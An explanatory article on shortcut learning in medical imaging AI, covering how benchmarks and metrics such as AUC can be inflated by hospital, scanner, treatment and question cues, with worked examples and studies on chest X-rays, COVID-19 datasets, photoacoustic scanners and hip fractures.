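# Shortcut learning in medical imaging AI, and models that answer without the image

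## How medical image AI is scored, and what counts as a shortcut

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray, CT scan, microscope slide or other image of the body and returns a finding, a probability of disease or an answer in words. Developers judge it mostly by running it on images for which they already have the right answers and scoring how often it agrees. Shortcut learning occurs when a model's score comes from something other than the disease in the image, such as the look of images from one hospital's scanner or the wording of a question.

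A model can get the top score on a medical image benchmark without seeing any images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that cannot take images as input. It ranked first on a standard benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, ahead of radiologists and of leading models that were given the X-rays. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can read X-rays, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

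### The models and their answer keys

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one number for each label it covers. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a typical one on chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. It has fifteen outputs, fourteen for findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart and one for COVID-19. A higher output means the network more strongly predicts that label, and the user picks a threshold above which to call the patient ill.

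A vision-language model takes images and text together and replies in text. Developers commonly build one on top of a large language model, so it has already been trained on a lot of text, including medical text, before it is trained on any scans. Researchers usually test it with visual question answering, in which it gets an image, a question about the image, and often a list of options. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that the text-only model topped. The benchmark has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. Nearly three quarters of the questions are about which finding is present or absent, and most of the rest are about what disease would explain a finding or where the finding is.

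Having radiologists label hundreds of thousands of X-rays afresh would be very expensive, so developers use software to extract the right answers from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to train a model: have it predict many yes-or-no labels taken from reports, or have it write the report itself. Pal and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the exam questions too. They gave it only the reports so that it could not misdescribe an X-ray.

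Radiology reports are a good source of labels, but those labels can reflect more than the image. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the radiologist may have known the patient's blood results, in which case the label rests partly on information that is not in the image. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, adds that labels from reports can carry over the writer's uncertainty and documentation habits. Laboratory labels can record disease that the image does not show. One of the COVID-19 collections that DeGrave and colleagues used took its labels from PCR and blood tests, so some of its positive X-rays may show nothing wrong. A model that classified all of those correctly might be using a shortcut.

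Radiologists compared 200 ReXVQA questions with the X-rays and found one that did not match. This suggests that the answer key is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the X-rays are needed to answer the questions.

Once the images are labeled, developers divide the collection into three parts. The model learns from the training set, the developers check its progress on a validation set, and they keep a test set aside until the end. The X-ray collection behind ReXVQA has 140,000 studies for training and 10,000 each for validation, a public test and a private test. The division is usually random, so the test images come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training images. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. An external test uses images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Castro and colleagues warn that developers often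 treat i.i.d. test results as a forecast of how a model will perform at new clinics, where patients and machines differ.

### What the numbers measure

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model labels ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it labels healthy. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when a disease is rare. If 20 in every 1,000 patients are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is right 98% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is only 50% for the same model, because its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%.

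Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the model catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every ill patient above every healthy one.

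*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing metrics, notes that AUC and balanced accuracy do not depend on how common the disease is, which makes them useful for comparing datasets. This can also make a model look better than it is when the disease is rare. At the hospital with 20 ill patients in 1,000, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in six would be correct, even though balanced accuracy would be 90%.

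On a multiple-choice question with K options, a random guess is right 1/K of the time. Chance is therefore 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for ReXVQA, so a score of 54% is barely above chance on the first and more than double chance on the second. But 1/K is the baseline only for a guesser who knows nothing. A model that has learned which kinds of answer tend to be right will beat it without seeing the image.

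All these numbers measure agreement with an answer key. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) contrast image analysis, which seldom has a direct measure of what people want to know, with athletics, where a stopwatch provides one. In one of their examples, an algorithm achieves near-perfect sensitivity by marking nearly all the diseased volume in a scan, but still misses whole lesions.

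### The step from score to ability

Pal and colleagues gave 200 ReXVQA cases to three radiology residents and to MedGemma, a vision-language model from Google. MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best resident 77.27%. The researchers called this a milestone at which AI exceeds expert humans at interpreting chest X-rays.

They found that MedGemma chose the right option more often. This shows that MedGemma is better at interpreting X-rays only if nobody can do this well on these questions without interpreting the X-ray. That assumption seems so natural that people seldom write it down, but it is false for ReXVQA, where a model without X-rays did better still. MedGemma may still have used the images. Asadi and colleagues claim only that the usual tests often cannot show whether models use images, not that models never use them.

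Animal psychologists have long known about shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, although rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues propose a similar rule of thumb for machine learning, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains the result well enough. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but they add that neural networks certainly can acquire such abilities.

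### Two definitions of a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues also gave the definition of a shortcut that much later work starts from. They illustrate it with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

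One definition of a shortcut classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails on images that differ in some systematic way, called out-of-distribution images. The intended rule works on all of them. All three rules work on the training images, so the network could learn any of them. If the test images are of the same kind as the training images, developers can't use the test score to tell a shortcut from the intended rule.

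This definition requires a failure, so it can miss shortcuts that still work on new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in a new hospital's images as in the old one's. If men test positive for COVID-19 more often at both hospitals, a classifier that relies on sex will keep part of its score on the external test, and sex would hardly count as a shortcut under a strict reading of the definition.

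Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, instead define a shortcut at the level of a single exam question, as a "construct-irrelevant signal" that lets a model answer above chance without using the image as intended. ("Construct" is the testing profession's word for the ability a test is meant to measure.) The definition doesn't require the model to fail elsewhere, but it does require someone to have stated what the question is meant to test.

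Neither version is standard. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that researchers still lack a single formal definition. It lists one definition based on changed data, one based on causation, and one that counts any feature as a shortcut if tiny adversarial changes to the input can break it. For medical images, it is enough to define a shortcut as a signal that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not the evidence that the test's makers set out to measure.

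### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how much a shortcut can raise a score. Hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 400 of them from ill patients, and Hospital B supplies another 1,000, 20 of them from ill patients. A classifier has learned to recognise A's images, perhaps by the lettering that A's machines print in the corner. It labels every image from A as ill and every image from B as healthy.

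| | Ill | Healthy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 420 | 1,580 | 95% | 62% | 69% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Hospital A alone | 400 | 600 | 100% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Hospital B alone | 20 | 980 | 0% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 0.5 |

Across both hospitals, the rule catches 400 of the 420 ill patients and clears 980 of the 1,580 healthy ones. Within either hospital, it gives every patient the same score, so it can't distinguish the ill from the healthy. A random split into training and test images would not expose this, because both sets would contain the same two hospitals in the same proportions. Metrics that ignore prevalence, such as AUC and balanced accuracy, would not expose it either, because they are calculated over the pooled patients, and the rule only looks accurate when the hospitals are pooled.

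The 0.79 comes from pairing every ill patient with every healthy one, which gives 420 × 1,580 = 663,600 pairs. In 59.1% of them, the ill patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 39.1%, both are from the same hospital, so the rule scores them equally. In the remaining 1.8%, it ranks them in the wrong order. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.591 + 0.391/2, or about 0.79.

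Real models are rarely this crude, but the same calculation works for a model that also has some skill. If a model ranks everyone from A above everyone from B, and has an AUC of *w* among the patients within each hospital, its pooled AUC is 0.591 + 0.391*w*. With a mediocre *w* of 0.7, the pooled AUC is 0.86. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would think quite well of the model, but the gain over 0.7 comes from ranking one hospital above the other and doesn't help patients in either.

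### Neighbouring terms

The example also helps distinguish several terms that papers use loosely. The hospital is a *confounder*, a factor linked to both the disease label and how the image looks. Castro and colleagues use the term strictly, to mean a common cause. For example, sunlight damages skin and raises vitamin D, so vitamin D levels predict skin damage without causing it. Many machine-learning papers call the tell-tale feature itself the confounder, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against. The lettering in the corner is an *artefact*, something the imaging process left behind. An artefact doesn't make the score misleading if it appears equally often in images of ill and healthy patients.

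The survey also distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the data, such as lettering and illness occurring together, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Wang and colleagues make the same point about exam questions, where a cue can be present, and a model can even mention it, without the answer depending on it. Showing that a network can recognise the hospital is therefore a reason for suspicion, but further experiments have to show whether the diagnosis depends on that information.

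*Overfitting* is a different fault with a different remedy. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training images, and an ordinary test set catches this, whereas a model using the hospital rule passes the same test. *Leakage* means that test items, near copies of them or the same patients were in the training data. The collection behind ReXVQA holds 170,000 studies from 109,722 patients, so many patients must appear more than once, and splitting such a collection by study would put some patients in both the training and test sets. A model can answer a leaked item by recalling it from training, without having learned any general rule.

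The last category is *legitimate clinical context*, such as the patient's age, the complaint, or surgery in the past week, all of which doctors properly use. Some cues are hard to classify because no property of a cue marks it as context rather than a shortcut.

### Four hard cases

A chest tube is a drain that doctors push between the ribs to let out air or fluid from around the lung. A model that checks whether the tube is in the right place should look at the tube. But the tube is a shortcut if the model is meant to detect a collapsed lung, which is a common reason for putting one in. A model that relies on the tube finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and who therefore need the model least. This shortcut doesn't depend on a confounder, because the tube is a consequence of the disease.

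A patient's age looks like a matter for the medical record, but it is in the picture too. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to tell patients of 60 and over from younger ones and got AUCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on two large chest X-ray collections. Deleting the age field therefore hides little. They divide an image into *x*<sub>Z</sub>, the structures that the disease causes, and *x*<sub>A</sub>, the traces of a personal attribute such as age, and call a dataset unbiased when

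p(y | x<sub>Z</sub>) = p(y | x<sub>Z</sub>, x<sub>A</sub>).

The equation holds when the traces of age add nothing to the prediction of the label *y* once the disease structures are known. When it fails, a model trained to make as few errors as possible will use age, because doing so reduces its errors on that data. For example, an enlarged heart is more common in older people. Age is a shortcut if the claim is that the model measures hearts, but a model meant to estimate who is likely to have heart disease should use it.

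The portable scanner is a less clear case. Patients too sick to stand are X-rayed in bed, often with a portable machine, and the images look different. Severity of illness causes both the choice of machine and many of the findings, so it is a confounder in the strict sense. A model that answers "pneumonia" because it detects a portable machine has not detected the disease itself. The cue does carry real information for predicting which patients will deteriorate, but the staff who sent for the machine already have that information, so a risk score based on it adds nothing. Removing every trace of the machine also has risks, because scanner and site effects can interact with how visible a lesion is. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that a crude correction may therefore remove signs of disease too.

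Relying on disease prevalence can be a shortcut, but it is correct reasoning when the goal is to estimate the probability that a particular patient is ill. For example, a shadow on an image might be ten times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. In hospital A, where 40% of patients are ill, the shadow raises the probability of illness to 87%. In hospital B, where 2% are ill, the same shadow raises it to 17%. A doctor or model that ignored this difference would estimate the probability incorrectly. A model that has learned hospital A's prevalence will also be wrong if that prevalence changes. If the hospital starts screening healthy people and its prevalence falls to 2%, the model will still give a probability of 87% when the correct figure is 17%. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes this failure for groups of patients: a model that has learned an unfair difference in prevalence gives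 the wrong probabilities where that difference is absent, and so over-diagnoses some groups or under-diagnoses others. The paper also acknowledges that some differences in prevalence are not unfair.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what is claimed about the model. Given an AUC of 0.79, someone might claim that "the model sees pneumonia in the lungs" or that "the model sorts the patients of these two hospitals by their risk of pneumonia." If the model relies on which hospital an image came from, the first claim is false, but the second is true as long as the two hospitals stay as they are.

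Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is claimed to do, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. But once someone has fixed the claim, whether a chest tube is evidence for it is a medical question with an answer. The data alone don't determine the claim. Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal stories can fit the same dataset equally well, so an expert in the field has to decide, for each causal pathway, which information a model should keep. The practical danger is that a developer who chooses the claim after seeing the score can always find one that the score supports.

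### Wrong pixels, missing pixels, no pixels

Researchers report three kinds of result under the heading of shortcuts, and readers easily take one for another.

In some studies, the model has the whole image but uses the wrong part of it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small letters that mark left and right between an X-ray from a COVID-19 patient and one from a patient without the disease. The predictions shifted towards the disease status that usually went with the letters, and they shifted more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. This is direct evidence that these classifiers rely partly on the lettering in ordinary images.

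Other studies remove the relevant pixels, for instance by blacking out the lungs, and measure how well a model can classify what remains. In the two-hospital example, the corner lettering would survive the mask and the AUC would stay at 0.79. A high score shows that the rest of the image carries information about the label, but not that a model given the full image relies on it. If the researchers trained a new model on the masked images, the score reflects what the dataset contains, and a model given the full images might have used the lungs instead. Running an existing model on masked images does test that model, but the result is harder to interpret because the model was not trained on masked images.

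The text-only model at the top of ReXVQA belongs to a third group, in which the model receives no image. Only models that take text can score above chance this way. A pure image classifier without an image has no input, so it gives every patient the same score and gets an AUC of 0.5. A vision-language model still has the question, the answer options and what it learned from text in training. If the two-hospital test had been an exam whose questions began with the hospital's name, a model could have reached 0.79 by reading the first line. Success without images shows that the exam can be answered without them, but it doesn't show which part of an image a model uses when it has one, or whether it uses the image at all.

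Fixing one of these faults can leave another in place. Collecting X-rays from forty hospitals, with the same share of ill patients at each, would break the link between lettering and disease, but it would not fix a question whose wording gives the answer away. Rewriting the question would have no effect on a classifier that doesn't take questions as input.

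## Recognising the hospital, the scanner or the dataset

A chest X-ray picks up traces of its origin at every step from the X-ray room to the dataset. Staff usually take the X-ray from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back if the patient is stuck in bed, which changes how the shoulders and heart appear in the image. A technician places a small metal marker in the field of view to show the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different markers. The scanner and its maker's software set the contrast and sharpness, and the hospital's archive may add text. Finally, whoever assembles the dataset crops, shrinks and compresses the files, which alters the borders and the fine texture.

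These traces predict disease only when it is more common among patients from one source than another. A marker can then be easier to learn than pneumonia, because it looks much the same on every image from one hospital, whereas pneumonia is often a faint shadow that differs from patient to patient.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much recognising the hospital can distort a model's score. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Knowing only that an image came from Mount Sinai rather than the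 NIH therefore raises the odds of a pneumonia label more than fortyfold.

The researchers trained three versions of DenseNet-121, a common image network at the time, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept the Indiana images as an external test for all three. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
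|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals barely changed how well the network ranked patients within either one, yet its AUC on the pooled test from both hospitals was 0.931. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same test.

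The rest follows from the arithmetic of the two-hospital example. The published figures imply that if every ill patient is paired with every healthy one, about 74% of the pairs have an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. Suppose a network ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and ranked patients within each hospital only as well as the bottom row of the table shows. Its pooled AUC would be 0.93, the same as the real network's.

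The score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because the pooled figure was too high to begin with. Pooling doesn't appear to have damaged the network, since 0.815 was the best Indiana result of the three. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, and the ranking of the three networks there is uncertain.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal markers helped a lot, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the marker would have done very little to hide the hospital.

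Using images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they later checked the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

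This shows that a network can recognise the source. To test whether a pneumonia network uses this ability, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
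|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on the pooled test and worse in Indiana. When the two hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, its results on the two tests were nearly the same. The gains on the pooled test are clearly larger than chance would produce. Each Indiana figure has an uncertainty of about ±0.09, so the pattern across them is more persuasive than any single figure.

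### COVID-19 from separate sources

In Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. In many of the COVID-19 datasets of 2020, the source of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative X-rays from another. Every systematic difference between the collections was therefore also a difference between positive and negative X-rays.

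DeGrave, Janizek and Lee deliberately recreated this situation. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, when their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), warned that such shortcuts could cause diagnostic errors in clinics. One training set combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The other was meant to be better, because the same research team had published both its positive and its negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain. But the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, while the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital and a different period.

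Networks trained on either set had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same set, but 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other set. The drop removed roughly half of their margin over chance, so drawing both classes from one region had not fixed the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues, in three ways. They first made saliency maps, which give each pixel a number for its influence on the output. For pixel *i* of an image *x*, their method calculates the average of

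(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub>,

where *f* is the network's output, x′ is a random X-ray without COVID-19 and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the reference image into the patient's image and records how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that someone had drawn on the published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

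A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not what the network responds to there. So the researchers also trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 as X-rays with it, and the reverse. This network made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the redrawn images, so the redrawing had captured most of what the classifiers relied on. However, it had changed real signs of disease and shortcuts together.

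Editing one feature at a time isolates that feature's effect, as the marker swaps described earlier did. In one pair of images, the swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and cut them nearly 300-fold for the patient who had it. In another image, from a patient without COVID-19, moving the shoulders and collarbones to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, not averages over all patients, but random patches of the same size very rarely had effects as large.

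DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They argue that about half of that performance disappeared on external data, and that part of the rest could come from cues such as sex and patient position, which carry over to new hospitals. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much those cues contributed to the remaining performance.

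Many other teams had used data with similar faults. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for papers on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 and reviewed in detail the 61 that passed their relevance and quality checks. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Forty-seven of the 61 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

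Sixteen papers took their comparison group from a collection of pneumonia X-rays in which every patient was between one and five years old, and most did not mention this. A model trained on those images and on images of adults with COVID-19 can score well by telling children from adults. Some developers also used what the review calls "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine older datasets under a new name and sometimes include the same images twice. One paper reported an external test on a collection that contained both of its training datasets, so training data leaked into the test. The review's count of flaws in design and reporting shows how widespread the conditions for shortcut learning were. It does not show how many models had learned a shortcut, because the review did not test each model for them.

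### Contrast and sharpness

Developers can crop markers and arrows out of an image, but not contrast and sharpness, which are properties of the whole image and also make disease visible. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested whether these two properties alone were enough to predict a COVID-19 diagnosis.

Researchers took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, randomly split them in half, and changed either the contrast or the sharpness of one half. Then they trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since none of the images showed disease, the networks could learn only the change in contrast or sharpness.

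Each detector had to pass two checks before use. The first used X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where COVID-19 patients and other patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. A detector that reacted to the disease itself would have separated the two groups, so a detector passed only if it could not tell them apart. For the second check, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's X-rays, and the detector had to separate the groups. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 on the first check, and the detectors separated the groups perfectly on the second.

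Zhang and colleagues ran the detectors on COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection. The sharpness detector separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with 0.81. Neither had been trained on images of COVID-19 patients. On three collections that medical professionals had put together, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

One of those three came from Valencia, as did the COVID-19 images in DeGrave and colleagues' second training set. The negative images in that training set came from an older collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues used positive and negative images that 11 Valencian hospitals took during the same three months. Whether source differences become a shortcut depends on how a developer pairs positive and negative images, so the same hospital's X-rays can be safe in one dataset and misleading in another.

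### Shortcuts or different patients

A lower score at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. The new patients may have milder disease, or the hospital may label disease by different rules. In Zech and colleagues' study, the labelling software counted a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites. The score of the network trained only on NIH images fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Since its training images came from only one of the two hospitals, it can't have learned to tell them apart, so different patients and labels may well explain the fall.

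An experiment can separate the two explanations by keeping the test patients and labels fixed and changing something else, such as the training data. The experiment with skewed training sets did this by testing every network on the same Indiana images. However, in the most skewed sets, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases came from a single hospital, so the network was also trained on a narrower range of pneumonia. That might explain part of its worse performance on the Indiana images, but it would not explain its better performance on the pooled test.

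Swapping a marker is a cleaner test, because it changes neither the patient nor the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also checked the labels by relabelling the Valencia images, whose original labels came from laboratory tests. They counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap between internal and external results remained. It also remained with simpler networks, so a network does not need to be very large to pick up such cues.

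Zhang and colleagues answered the objection about difficult patients by comparing two COVID-19 classifiers. They trained one on COVIDx and the other on the Henry Ford images, then tested both on the same three external datasets.

| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Valencia | US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

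If the outside patients had been harder to diagnose, the Henry Ford model's score would have dropped as well. Its result also suggests that better data can reduce the problem, since it was trained on ill and healthy patients from the same hospitals over the same period, and its internal score was lower but held up elsewhere. However, the two training sets differ in more than contrast and sharpness, so the other model's drop can be attributed to the COVIDx data as a whole but not to those two properties in particular.

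Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) varied the link between scanner and disease in small steps in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. The paper appeared in June and was the source for an October 2026 report about biased AI in photoacoustic imaging. A photoacoustic scanner fires laser pulses into the body and detects the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The researchers examined four scanners of the same model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, broken sensors and laser energy.

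The dataset contained calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had narrowed leg arteries, taken with two scanners. After a five-step correction had removed most of the visible differences between the scanners' images, a network still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. From a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

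Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on datasets with different correlations between scanner and disease. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the disease is equally common on both scanners and 1 or −1 when all the ill people were scanned on one and all the healthy people on the other. If there are equal numbers of ill and healthy people and both scanners are used equally, a value of 0.5 or −0.5 means 75% of the people on one scanner are ill, compared with 25% on the other.

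A classifier trained at that level did well on test sets with the same or a stronger link, and got steadily worse as the researchers weakened the link and then reversed it. A classifier trained with no link performed similarly on all of them. The bias was already visible at 0.25, which under the same assumptions means 62.5% ill on one scanner and 37.5% on the other. A study with two clinics could easily produce such a difference by accident.

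Differences between patients can't explain this pattern, because the researchers drew all the test sets from the same pool of people. But the two scanners were different versions of the same model, so the result doesn't show that two identical machines would cause the same problem. The disease was also fairly hard to detect (an AUC of about 0.77), while the scanner was very easy to identify. Bender and colleagues expect a shortcut to matter less where the disease is easier to detect or the scanners are harder to tell apart.

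### Whether newer models still encode the source

The chest X-ray networks in these experiments are outdated. Zech and colleagues' DenseNet had about 7 million parameters and learned to recognise a few diagnoses from labelled X-rays. Developers now often start from a foundation model and adapt it to many tasks. A foundation model is a large network that has learned general features from a very large number of images, often with their reports.

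The public images used to train such models still contain signs of their source. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. They gave all the files the same format, compression and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear. A network identified the correct collection 99.28% of the time, against 25% by chance. Accuracy was 98.96% when the images showed only the heart, the lungs and the large vessels near them, and 88.6% when they showed only thin outlines of the organs. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect recognition of the same four collections.

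Both studies trained networks specifically to identify the source, so they show what source information the images contain, not what a diagnostic model retains. To test what a model retains, researchers train a simple classifier to predict the source using only the finished model's embedding, the list of numbers into which it converts an image. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, could still recover information about the source this way. But their main image networks were small, and their collection had no verified hospital labels, so they used folder names in its records instead.

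They also tried to remove the information. The method that removed the most also reduced the model's usefulness the most, while a milder one removed less and did less harm. Bouaziz and Chebouba's *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, similarly found that training a network to hide which hospital an image came from sometimes improved its results at a new hospital, but not reliably.

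Neither Dack and Dai nor Bouaziz and colleagues tested the larger foundation models in current use, such as Google's MedGemma, so their results don't show how much information about an image's source those models retain. A model may also retain this information without using it for diagnosis. Bender and colleagues' classifier, trained on data with no link between scanner and disease, still encoded the scanner in its early layers, but this didn't make its diagnoses worse. A foundation model that encodes the hospital may be equally harmless until a developer adapts it to a dataset in which the hospital predicts the disease.

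Such datasets are still in use. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) list scanner patterns, borders, text and compression among the shortcuts a model can learn. They train on a compiled collection of COVID-19, pneumonia and normal X-rays from Kaggle, a website for sharing data, and add a penalty that pushes the network's attention towards the lungs. The penalty should make the network rely less on markers and borders. It is less effective at preventing the network from recognising the source, since Dack and Dai's network could identify which collection an X-ray came from using little more than the lungs and heart.

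## Using traces of treatment, patient identity and hospital records

A model that recognises the hospital often does worse at a new one, so an external test can expose the problem. Other shortcuts are more likely to keep working at new hospitals. Many patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain whichever hospital treats them, and old people who have just fallen are more likely to have broken a hip wherever they live. A model that relies on signs of treatment or of who the patient is can therefore keep much of its score at other hospitals without detecting the condition itself.

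### Hip fractures and hospital records

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much of a fracture model's score came from information about patients and their hospital care. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, of which 3% showed a fracture according to the radiologists' notes. For each image, they also had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and the order's priority.

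Models given only the X-ray predicted all of these facts better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself.

The researchers then predicted fractures from the records, using only facts that the hospital had when it took the X-ray.

| Information given to the model | AUC for fracture |
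|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.78 |
| Patient facts | 0.79 |
| Hospital handling | 0.89 |
| X-ray and patient facts | 0.86 |
| X-ray, patient facts and hospital handling | 0.91 |

A model that wasn't given the X-ray did better than the model that was, and adding the X-ray to the facts about hospital handling didn't improve the result. A model that uses only metadata, the recorded facts that accompany an image, is called a metadata-only baseline. It shows what score is possible without the image. An image model that scores no higher may still have detected some fractures, but its score isn't evidence that it did.

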